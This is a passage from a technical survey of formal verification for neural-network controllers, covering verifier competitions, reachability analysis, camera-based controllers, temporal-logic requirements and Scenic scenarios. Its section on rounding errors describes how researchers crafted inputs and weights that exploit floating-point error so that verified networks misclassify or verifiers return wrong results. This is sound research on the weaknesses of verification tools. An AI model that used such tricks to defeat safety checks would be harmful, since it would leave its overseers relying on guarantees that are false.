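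For training, Vehicle produces a loss function that measures how badly the network violates the specification. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. This helps because networks often fail to learn such a property from examples alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network meets the specification, so the developers still have to verify it.

Agda receives the contract as a statement that the program's proof can use, but it doesn't receive the network's weights. Agda accepts the statement if Vehicle has a record of a successful verification. The record includes a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so if someone retrains the network, the Agda proof stops working until the verifier has run again.

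The queries and the Agda statement use the same scaling because they come from the same text, but the code in the car still has to match that scaling. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations into queries and loss functions preserve the specification's meaning, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. Agda also cannot check Marabou's answer. The whole chain assumes exact real arithmetic, which car computers do not use.

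### What network verifiers can settle

The best evidence of what network verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It propagates linear bounds through the layers and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The table gives its results on six groups of tasks.

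| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (image classifiers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
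| Traffic signs (weights of +1 or −1) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are almost two thousand times smaller than VGG16, but they contain more complicated operations, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of their tasks unresolved. Some of the VGG16 tasks are also less demanding because they change only a single pixel.

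Most of the image tasks concern local robustness, but a program needs a contract that covers every input it might send to the network. The verifiers can prove such contracts mainly for small networks with few inputs. The Cersyve group of tasks comes closest to what a control program needs. It combines the controller, a model of the plant and a safety certificate in a single network. The tasks cover the whole bounded state space, and one of the two conditions is that a system in the certified safe region stays there.

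Verifiers are being applied to a wider range of networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list VGG16 and the vision transformers in the extended track, which is for tasks that fewer than half of the entrants voted for. A year later both were in the main track. But α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 tasks in a new group, which includes robustness questions chosen because it had already failed to settle them within 1,000 seconds.

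### Rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a proof that ignores rounding can be wrong for the network that actually runs. Working with image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify, they first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong label. Finally, they added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels until the running network gave a wrong label.

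They built such images for several implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Each implementation needed its own images because each rounds differently. These attacks started from dimmed images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures around unaltered test images.

Since 2026, VNN-COMP has given full points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample does not count against a tool that reported a proof. On one set of 50 cruise-control tasks, α,β-CROWN reported that the property held in 34, and PyRAT reported violations in 17. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one task. Neither was penalized, presumably because of this rule.

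Rounding matters most when a proof has no slack. The car's contract uses the whole road, since 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3. A designer could prove the contract with 1.24 in place of 1.25, leaving a spare centimetre, which is enough if somebody has shown that rounding can't move the car further than that. Without such a bound, the margin is only a guess, particularly if the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks with weights chosen so that rounding makes another verifier, CROWN, return wrong results.

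They recommend that verifiers model the arithmetic of the deployed system, or that designers use networks that compute with integers. Modelling the arithmetic is difficult because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not fix that order, and some libraries choose it at run time. PyRAT's developers claim soundness for floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, excluding graphics cards.

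### Bugs in the verifier and checkable proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that the property holds can't be checked this way. In the 2026 main track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times, nnenum 58 times and α,β-CROWN once for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

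A tool's clean record is weak evidence that its proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and learn of an error only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while no other tool managed more than 123. It had settled only 49 of 200 tasks on ordinary image classifiers, which is a reason to doubt the transformer result. But the designers of the transformer tasks had removed the cases where a standard attack finds a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT received full marks. Two other groups of tasks address this weakness. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from SoundnessBench.

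A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, as Marabou can. Once each ReLU is fixed to one of its two cases, only linear constraints remain, and a short calculation can show that they conflict. For example, if the network's constraints imply *c* ≤ 3 and a violation requires *c* ≥ 5, adding them gives 0 ≥ 2, which is impossible. The checker confirms one such contradiction for every combination of cases that the verifier left open.

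Marabou's built-in proof checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that also lets them prove the checker correct. It uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Daggitt and colleagues want Agda to check proofs of this kind instead of accepting Vehicle's record. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Such proofs would expose bugs in the verifier, but a proof about exact real numbers would still not cover rounding in the deployed network.

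### Missing language support

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that many of these problems are failures of language design. When they wrote in 2025, the competition's format for properties, VNN-LIB, had no formal definition, could refer to only one network at a time, and offered no way to name and reuse a definition. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. ONNX had similar defects. For example, its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence with no formula.

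They list five things that a verification language should provide: a precise meaning, support for the embedding gap, support for the gap between the verified network and its implementation, checkable proofs, and training towards the specification. They judge that no tool provides all five. In their view, Vehicle lacks support for the implementation gap and checkable proofs, Marabou provides only those two, and α,β-CROWN provides none. Several of them develop Vehicle or Marabou, so they are partly assessing their own work.

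The community has since fixed part of this. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and types, and it allows a property to involve several networks. Every group of tasks in that year's main track came with a version in the new format. For ONNX, a working group has started on a stricter profile for safety-related systems, which Cordeiro and colleagues described in 2025 as still at a very early stage.

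## Proving safety when the program steers a physical system

In Racetrack and the cross-wind example, the vehicle moves in discrete steps computed by simple arithmetic. A real car or aircraft moves continuously, and its equations of motion usually have no exact solution. Reachability analysis can still prove such a system safe. It computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in at a given time after starting from a given set of states, and checks that this set never contains an unsafe state.

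### One control period at a time

Most digital controllers read the state at regular intervals and hold their output constant in between. The interval is the control period. Let *x* be the plant's state, such as position and speed, and *u* the network's output. The plant follows a differential equation ẋ = *f*(*x*, *u*). Starting from a set *R*₀ of possible states, the analysis repeats four steps:

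1. It bounds the outputs that the network can return for any state in the current set *R*ₖ.
2. It pushes *R*ₖ through the plant's equation for one control period, allowing any constant *u* within those bounds. This produces a set that covers the whole period and a set *R*ₖ₊₁ for its end.
3. It checks that the set for the whole period does not meet the unsafe set.
4. It returns to step 1 with *R*ₖ₊₁.

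Step 3 has to cover the whole period because a vehicle can hit an obstacle partway through and be clear of it at the start and end. The proof normally holds up to a fixed final time. But if *R*ₖ₊₁ lies entirely inside an earlier set, the proof also covers all later times, as with a fixpoint in abstract interpretation.

### How the computed set outgrows the true one

Suppose the plant follows *x*⁺ = *x* + 0.5*u*, where *x*⁺ is the state one step later, and the network computes *u* = −*x*. The state then halves at every step. If *x* starts in [0.9, 1.1], the set of possible states after one step is exactly [0.45, 0.55].

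An analysis that passes only intervals between the network and the plant gets a different answer, [0.35, 0.65], because it treats the state and the network's output as independent. It correctly finds that *u* lies in [−1.1, −0.9], so 0.5*u* lies in [−0.55, −0.45]. It then adds this interval to the state's interval, [0.9, 1.1]. The lower end of the sum combines a state of 0.9 with the output for a state of 1.1, which cannot happen.

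| Step | Computed set | Width | True set | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.2 | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.2 |
| 1 | [0.35, 0.65] | 0.3 | [0.45, 0.55] | 0.1 |
| 2 | [0.025, 0.475] | 0.45 | [0.225, 0.275] | 0.05 |
| 3 | [−0.2125, 0.4625] | 0.675 | [0.1125, 0.1375] | 0.025 |

The computed width grows 1.5-fold at each step while the true width halves. If states above 2 are unsafe, the proof fails at step 8, when the computed set reaches about 2.57, although the real state never exceeds 1.1. Halving the starting interval delays the failure by fewer than two steps. Program analysis loses relations between variables in the same way, but a controller may run for hundreds of periods, so the error has more time to build up.

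### Sets that keep the dependence

The remedy is to describe the state and the network's output with the same symbols. If the starting state is *x* = 1 + 0.1α, where α ranges from −1 to 1, then the output is *u* = −1 − 0.1α. The next state is 1 + 0.1α + 0.5(−1 − 0.1α) = 0.5 + 0.05α, which ranges over exactly [0.45, 0.55]. A zonotope is a set of this form, with a centre plus fixed multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1.

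A real network also contains ReLUs, which a straight line can't match. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, a zonotope tool can replace ReLU(*z*) with 0.5*z* + 0.25 and add a new symbol for the error, which lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use a curve instead. For the same input range, their formula gives (*z* + 1)²/4, with an error between −0.25 and 0, so the error band is half as wide. To carry such curves through the loop, they use polynomial zonotopes, which are sets of the form

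*c* + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) *g*ᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ *h*ⱼ, with every α and β between −1 and 1.

Here *c*, *g*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are fixed vectors and the exponents *E* are whole numbers. The α symbols can appear in several terms, so the set can represent dependence. Each β appears once and represents an independent error. Applying a polynomial function to such a set gives another set of the same kind, with no loss of precision. But the description gets longer with every layer of the network, so for deep networks the tool has to keep simplifying it, which reduces precision somewhat.

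Star sets also use shared symbols, but add linear constraints on them, so a tool can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting the set. If the ReLU's input is *z* = α, one piece has α ≤ 0 and output 0, and the other has α ≥ 0 and output α. Each ReLU can double the number of pieces, so early tools merged them after each control period. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this merging often caused large over-approximations.

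A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For an angle θ between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, sin θ can be written as θ plus an error in the interval [−0.00017, 0.00017]. Taylor models suit the plant's equations and networks whose units apply a smooth S-shaped curve, such as the sigmoid or tanh, instead of a ReLU.

The main tools combine these descriptions in different ways:

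| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | Mainly star sets | CORA's methods, if the plant is nonlinear |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Its own reachability methods |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| POLAR | A polynomial for each unit | Taylor models |
| Verisig | Differential equations, later Taylor models | Taylor models |

The sigmoid satisfies a simple differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Verisig's original method uses this to rewrite the whole network as extra differential equations and analyse it together with the physical system.

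### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems, has had a category for neural-network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) covers the third edition, in which JuliaReach, NNV and Verisig were tried on seven benchmarks on their developers' own machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools run on 12 benchmarks on the same server: CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach, which combines the network bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, and immrax, which uses interval methods. The table shows selected results for three of these tools.

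| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane: stay within position and angle limits | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Quadrotor: reach a height and hold it | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
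| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a cart | Proved for a smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | Unknown | No result | Proved for a smaller starting set |

The size of the starting set explains many of these differences. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces to prove the quadrotor property, and the proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only after reducing the uncertainty in each of six variables to a hundredth of its original size.

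The way a network is trained also affects how quickly it can be verified. In the navigation task, two networks of the same size steer a robot round an obstacle. The developers trained one of them on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. Designers who plan to prove safety therefore have reason to consider the verifier when they choose a training method.

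No tool proved the docking or cart-pole property for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. The speed at the worst starting point is also very close to the limit (0.396 against 0.403), so even a slight over-approximation produces a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the docking property after halving the starting velocities, which puts the initial speed below the limit at any distance. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property runs to 10 seconds, so an error can build up over 500 control periods.

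Some results depend on how the tool models the control loop. Immrax assumes that the network updates its output continuously instead of holding it for a control period. Under that assumption, it found that a single-pendulum controller violates its requirement, whereas the other three tools proved that the same controller meets it with a 0.05-second period. The verdicts are compatible because they concern different systems, and only one of them applies to a given machine.

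In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, safety also depends on the pilot. Every second, a network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may comply with any of several accelerations. The requirement covers every choice, but the tools analysed one fixed rule for the pilot's choice at a time. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that leads closest to the other aircraft. The system therefore fails the requirement at that initial descent rate.

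All these networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved tasks barely changed. The largest advance was in speed, where JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 232 seconds to 66.

### Controllers that see through a camera

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. A later section describes how researchers used VerifAI to search for failures of TaxiNet.

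The system has only two important state variables, but reachability analysis fails at its first step, which is to bound the network's outputs. That step requires a mathematical description of the images a real camera might record, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established description exists yet. Researchers have either replaced the camera with a second network that generates images, or replaced both the camera and the perception network with a table of error rates.

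### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) took the first approach with a much smaller taxiing network, which reads greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. They collected 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway and used them to train a generator, a network that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers and produces a plausible image. The extra numbers account for variation that the position and heading do not determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

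Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle for each cell, and found all the cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its initial heading is reasonably close to straight. From any position and a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

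The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover rain, darkness or another aircraft on the runway. To measure how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce. Most of the distances were small, but the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. An analyst could close this gap by also proving that the controller tolerates pixel changes of that size, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. Covering other weather would require new images and a new generator.

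Their method also loses precision because it treats the steering angle as independent of the state, as in the halving example, and because it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) addressed the first problem with star sets and the second by joining two control steps into one larger network, so rounding occurs half as often. For the taxiing aircraft, the final region shrank from 661 cells to 240.

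They then tried an emergency braking system that acts every 0.05 seconds and uses a larger, convolutional image network. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even with the obstacle 60 metres away and the car almost stationary. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and a car at 0.3 metres per second moves at most 0.015 metres in a step. That is enough to touch the next cell, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps the computed reachable set includes the obstacle, although the car could have travelled only 1.5 metres.

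With three steps joined, the analysis proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to 5 made the car easier to verify but slightly less safe. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because the analysis rounded less often, while simulation found 4.4% more crashing cells.

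### A table of errors in place of the camera and network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed TaxiNet itself, which has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They did not try to bound its outputs. Instead, they ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one state with another. They grouped headings into three classes and positions into five. These are the counts for heading:

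| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the chance of each next state. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the line.

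For example, suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The published tables and rules give a 27% chance that a wrong estimate makes it steer right. Once it is heading right, it has a 3.7% chance of steering right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. This path contributes 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%, to the probability of failure within two moves. PRISM adds up all such paths. In this coarse model, a single steering decision changes the heading by a whole class, so the figure is not an estimate for Boeing's aircraft.

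The model's size depends on the number of classes, not on the network, so PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps. The method also does not need access to the network's weights. However, it gives a probability rather than a proof that failure is impossible, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are a representative sample of what the aircraft will see and that conditions do not change over time. A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), relaxes the second assumption by building a separate error table for each environment condition.

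They also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals excluded any error that never occurred in the data. No left heading was estimated as right in 2,101 images, which suggests that this error is rare but does not show that it never happens.

Another weakness is that the model draws a new, independent error at every step. In reality, glare that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. The independence assumption matters most for a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images the network is likely to misread. About 82% of images pass. If one fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. The safeguard lowered both failure probabilities in the model.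 With independent images, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the sun is shining into the lens, all ten images could fail for the same reason, making the true chance far higher.

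## Writing down the requirement and the environment

When a controller depends on camera images, as TaxiNet does, engineers usually run the whole system in a simulator and search for a run that fails. They first have to write a requirement precise enough for a computer to score every run, and to describe the situations the system may face.

### Why the requirement does not mention pixels

To specify "recognises a pedestrian", an engineer would need a rule that determines, for any array of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Such a rule would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Labelled photographs don't supply the rule, because they give the right answer only for the images in the collection. Dreossi and colleagues consider a formal specification for this kind of task "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write.

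Their toolkit, VerifAI, scores the behaviour of the closed loop instead. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the pedestrian's exact position, so a short monitoring program can compute her distance from the car at every moment without processing images. The requirement still holds if the network misses a pedestrian on the far pavement, but the run fails if it misses one in the lane and the car hits her.

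VerifAI accepts a requirement as a metric temporal logic (MTL) formula, a numerical objective or arbitrary monitoring code. Many other tools use a close relative of MTL, signal temporal logic (STL), and the ideas below apply to both.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

A simulated run produces signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as speed. The basic STL formula is a comparison *h* ≥ 0, where *h* is computed from the signals. For instance, "speed at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Logical and temporal operators combine these comparisons into longer formulas.

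A run either satisfies or violates a formula, and the robustness value, ρ, measures by how much. The table shows the standard rules, as used in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026).

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 0 | The comparison holds now | *h* |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
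| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from *a* to *b* | The infimum (lowest value) of ρ(φ) over that time |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from *a* to *b* | The supremum (highest value) of ρ(φ) over that time |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment from *a* to *b*, and φ holds up to then | The supremum, over that moment, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) then and the infimum of ρ(φ) up to then |

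"And" takes the smaller value because the safety margin of a run that must meet two conditions is its margin on the one it comes closer to breaking. "Always" works like "and" across every moment, so it takes the smallest value over time, while "eventually" works like "or" and takes the largest. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

A positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it violates it. Zero settles neither.

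### A worked requirement: AT1

AT1 is a standard requirement in competitions between falsification tools. It applies to a simulated car with an automatic transmission, which starts at rest and runs for 50 seconds. The inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and the outputs are the speed, the engine speed and the gear. AT1 requires that the speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

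always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

By the rules in the table, its robustness value is the minimum of 120 − speed over those 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the highest speed.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two runs. Each throttle signal connects seven evenly spaced control points with straight lines, and the brake stays at zero. In the first run, the throttle is fully open at the first three points and closed at the rest. The speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window, so the robustness value is +0.42 and the run satisfies AT1. In the second run, the throttle is fully open throughout. The speed reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness value is −0.21 and the run is a counterexample.

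A true-or-false verdict would be the same for the first run and a gentle drive that peaks at 60, since both pass. Their robustness values are 0.42 and 60, and this difference can guide a search program towards full throttle early on. Finding a counterexample then becomes a minimisation problem, here over ten numbers (seven for the throttle and three for the brake).

The robustness value measures the margin in speed, not in time. In the first run, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds that AT1 covers, so this does not affect the value. Other definitions of robustness also account for timing, such as how long before a deadline a required event occurs.

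### How one signal can hide another

The rules compare numbers without regard to their units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls the result the scale problem. Its example requires a car to be moving faster than 20 km/h whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The requirement's value at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20.

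Suppose the engine turns steadily at 3,000 rpm. One car travels at 60 km/h and another at 21 km/h.

| Car | 4,000 − rpm | speed − 20 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 21 km/h | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The second car is much closer to breaking the speed condition, but both cars get the same value. Trying lower speeds doesn't improve the value, so the value can't guide a search toward them. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise both values to 60,000 and make the problem worse, even though the cars would be the same.

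An engineer can rescale each margin, for example by dividing the first by 4,000 and the second by 20. The values become 0.25 and 2 for the faster car, and 0.25 and 0.05 for the slower one. Taking the larger value for each car gives 2 for the faster and 0.25 for the slower, so the slower car now scores lower. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so every verdict stays the same. But the engineer has to choose the divisors, and different choices guide the search differently. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed way of combining the margins avoids the problem in general. Their method searches on one part of the formula at a time instead of combining the margins.

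### Requirements met for the wrong reason

A car that never moves satisfies AT1 with a robustness value of +120, the highest possible, so checking AT1 alone would not reveal a bug that disconnected the throttle.

The same thing happens, less visibly, with requirements that link a trigger to a response. Zhang and colleagues say that most specifications in industry have this form. An example for the braking car in the first section is "whenever the obstacle is closer than 30 metres, the brakes come on within half a second". If the car stays parked 100 metres away, the trigger never occurs and the requirement holds with a value of at least 100 − 30 = 70. A large positive value can therefore mean either that the system responded well or that the trigger never occurred.

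The usual remedy is to require some progress too. If AT1 is combined with "the speed reaches 50 within 20 seconds", the stationary car scores the smaller of 120 and −50, so it fails. The run that peaked at 119.6 keeps its value of +0.42. Engineers can also count how often the trigger occurred and ignore runs in which it never did.

Longer lists of requirements combine margins in metres, seconds and km/h in one formula, which brings back the scale problem. Some requirements also conflict, as when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line. ScenicRules, a benchmark covered in a later section, ranks requirements by priority.

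### Searching scenes instead of pixels

The second input is a description of the environment. VerifAI searches a semantic feature space, whose dimensions are properties of the scene such as each car's position, heading and colour. The positions and headings of three cars take only nine numbers, two for each position and one for each heading. The simulator turns each combination into images. Searching over the images directly would mean varying far more numbers, because a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, the size that TaxiNet takes as input, contains 216,000, and almost every combination of them looks like random noise.

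The space can include properties of the system under test as well as its surroundings. In one experiment, Dreossi and colleagues varied the position and orientation of every object, the colour of a broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car being tested.

A failure found this way is also easier to investigate, because an engineer can start from "the car crashes when the vehicle ahead is orange" instead of a list of 216,000 pixel values. However, the search is limited to images that the simulator can render from the chosen features, so it will not find a failure caused by dirt on the lens unless dirt is one of those features.

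Simple features can each have a range, but choosing values independently produces many nonsensical scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenic* that placing a dozen cars at random gives cars that face sideways or overlap. A useful description has to express relations between objects, such as "a car in the next lane, a few metres behind this one".

### A left turn in Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for describing the environment. A Scenic program defines a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes and how the road users in them behave. Each time the program runs, it samples one concrete situation for the simulator.

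Dreossi and colleagues used Scenic to recreate a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one described earlier. A self-driving Uber car was going straight through an intersection when a human driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had blocked each car's view of the other. The code fragment they published sets only the starting positions, because Scenic could not yet describe behaviour. The version below adapts it to the current syntax, adds a behaviour and two constraints, and leaves out the lane definitions.

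```
 1  behavior TurnWhenNear(gap):
 2      while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
 3          wait
 4      do TurnLeftBehavior()
 5  ego = new Car on egoLane.median
 6  turner = new Car on leftTurnLane.median, with behavior TurnWhenNear(Range(15, 40))
 7  spot = new OrientedPoint on blockLane.median
 8  new Car at spot offset by (Range(-0.5, 0.5), 0)
 9  new Car at spot offset by (Range(-0.5, 0.5), Range(-8, -5))
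10  require (distance from ego to turner) > 40
11  require not (ego can see turner)
```

**Lines 1–4** define a behaviour, a small program that controls one road user during the simulation. At every time step, the driver waits if the self-driving car is farther away than `gap`. Once the car is closer, the driver starts a left turn, which a library or the user defines elsewhere.

**Line 5** creates the ego car. "Ego" is Scenic's name for the object at the centre of the scenario, which here is the self-driving car. Scenic places it at a uniformly random point on the middle line of its lane. Cars face along the road by default. The listing gives the ego car no behaviour because the system under test drives it.

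**Line 6** creates the turning car and gives it the behaviour. `Range(15, 40)` draws a number uniformly between 15 and 40, so the driver turns when the ego car is between 15 and 40 metres away, depending on the run.

**Lines 7–9** create the stopped traffic. Line 7 picks a random point in the blocking lane and the road's direction there. Line 8 puts a car at that point, up to half a metre to the left or right. Line 9 puts a second car 5 to 8 metres behind it. Neither car has a behaviour, so both stand still.

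**Lines 10 and 11** constrain the starting scene. The two moving cars must start more than 40 metres apart, so that the turn has not already begun, and the ego car must not be able to see the turning car.

Scenic draws all the random values, checks the constraints, and draws again if any fails. It applies some constraints by default, for example that objects must not overlap. As Fremont and colleagues describe it, every object must also be visible from the ego car unless the user switches this rule off for that object. The user would have to do so here because of line 11. Constraints also change the probabilities. Line 5 alone makes every position in the lane equally likely, but line 10 removes the positions near the turning car.

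`require[0.5]` makes a constraint hold with a probability of at least one half. The `mutate` command adds random noise to an object's position and heading, so an engineer who has recorded one failure can produce many variations of the same scene.

In the original experiment, the ego car either kept a constant speed or braked hard when a simulated "smart intersection" warned it about the turning car. Running the scenario from many starting positions let Dreossi and colleagues determine how early the warning has to come to reliably prevent the crash.

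### Constraints on the scenario and requirements on the system

Scenic's `require` is easy to confuse with the requirement that the search tries to break. According to Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* guide, `require always` is followed by a condition that must hold at every time step, and Scenic rejects any simulation that violates the condition and samples a new one. If an engineer used it to require that the cars never touch, Scenic would discard every simulation with a crash, and the search would find none. The safety requirement belongs in the monitor, which scores runs, and `require` should only exclude situations that the engineer doesn't want to test.

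When the aim is to find one counterexample, it matters little how often drivers turn at 15 metres rather than 40, as long as both can occur. A program can even leave a value unspecified and let VerifAI's search choose it. But if the aim is to estimate a failure rate, the distribution in line 6 becomes part of the probability model *p*(*x*). The range used here is invented, so it would not support such an estimate.

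### What Scenic 3 added

Line 11 would not have worked properly before 2023. Earlier versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. They counted an object as visible if the corners of its box lay within the viewer's field of view, even if another object blocked the view. They would have counted the turning car behind the queue as visible and rejected the scenes that recreate the accident.

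*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with three-dimensional geometry, exact object shapes and a visibility check that traces rays from the viewer to the object. It also let programs use the full set of temporal operators in constraints. One statement can now require two cars to stay out of an intersection until a third has entered, which previously took an eight-line monitor.

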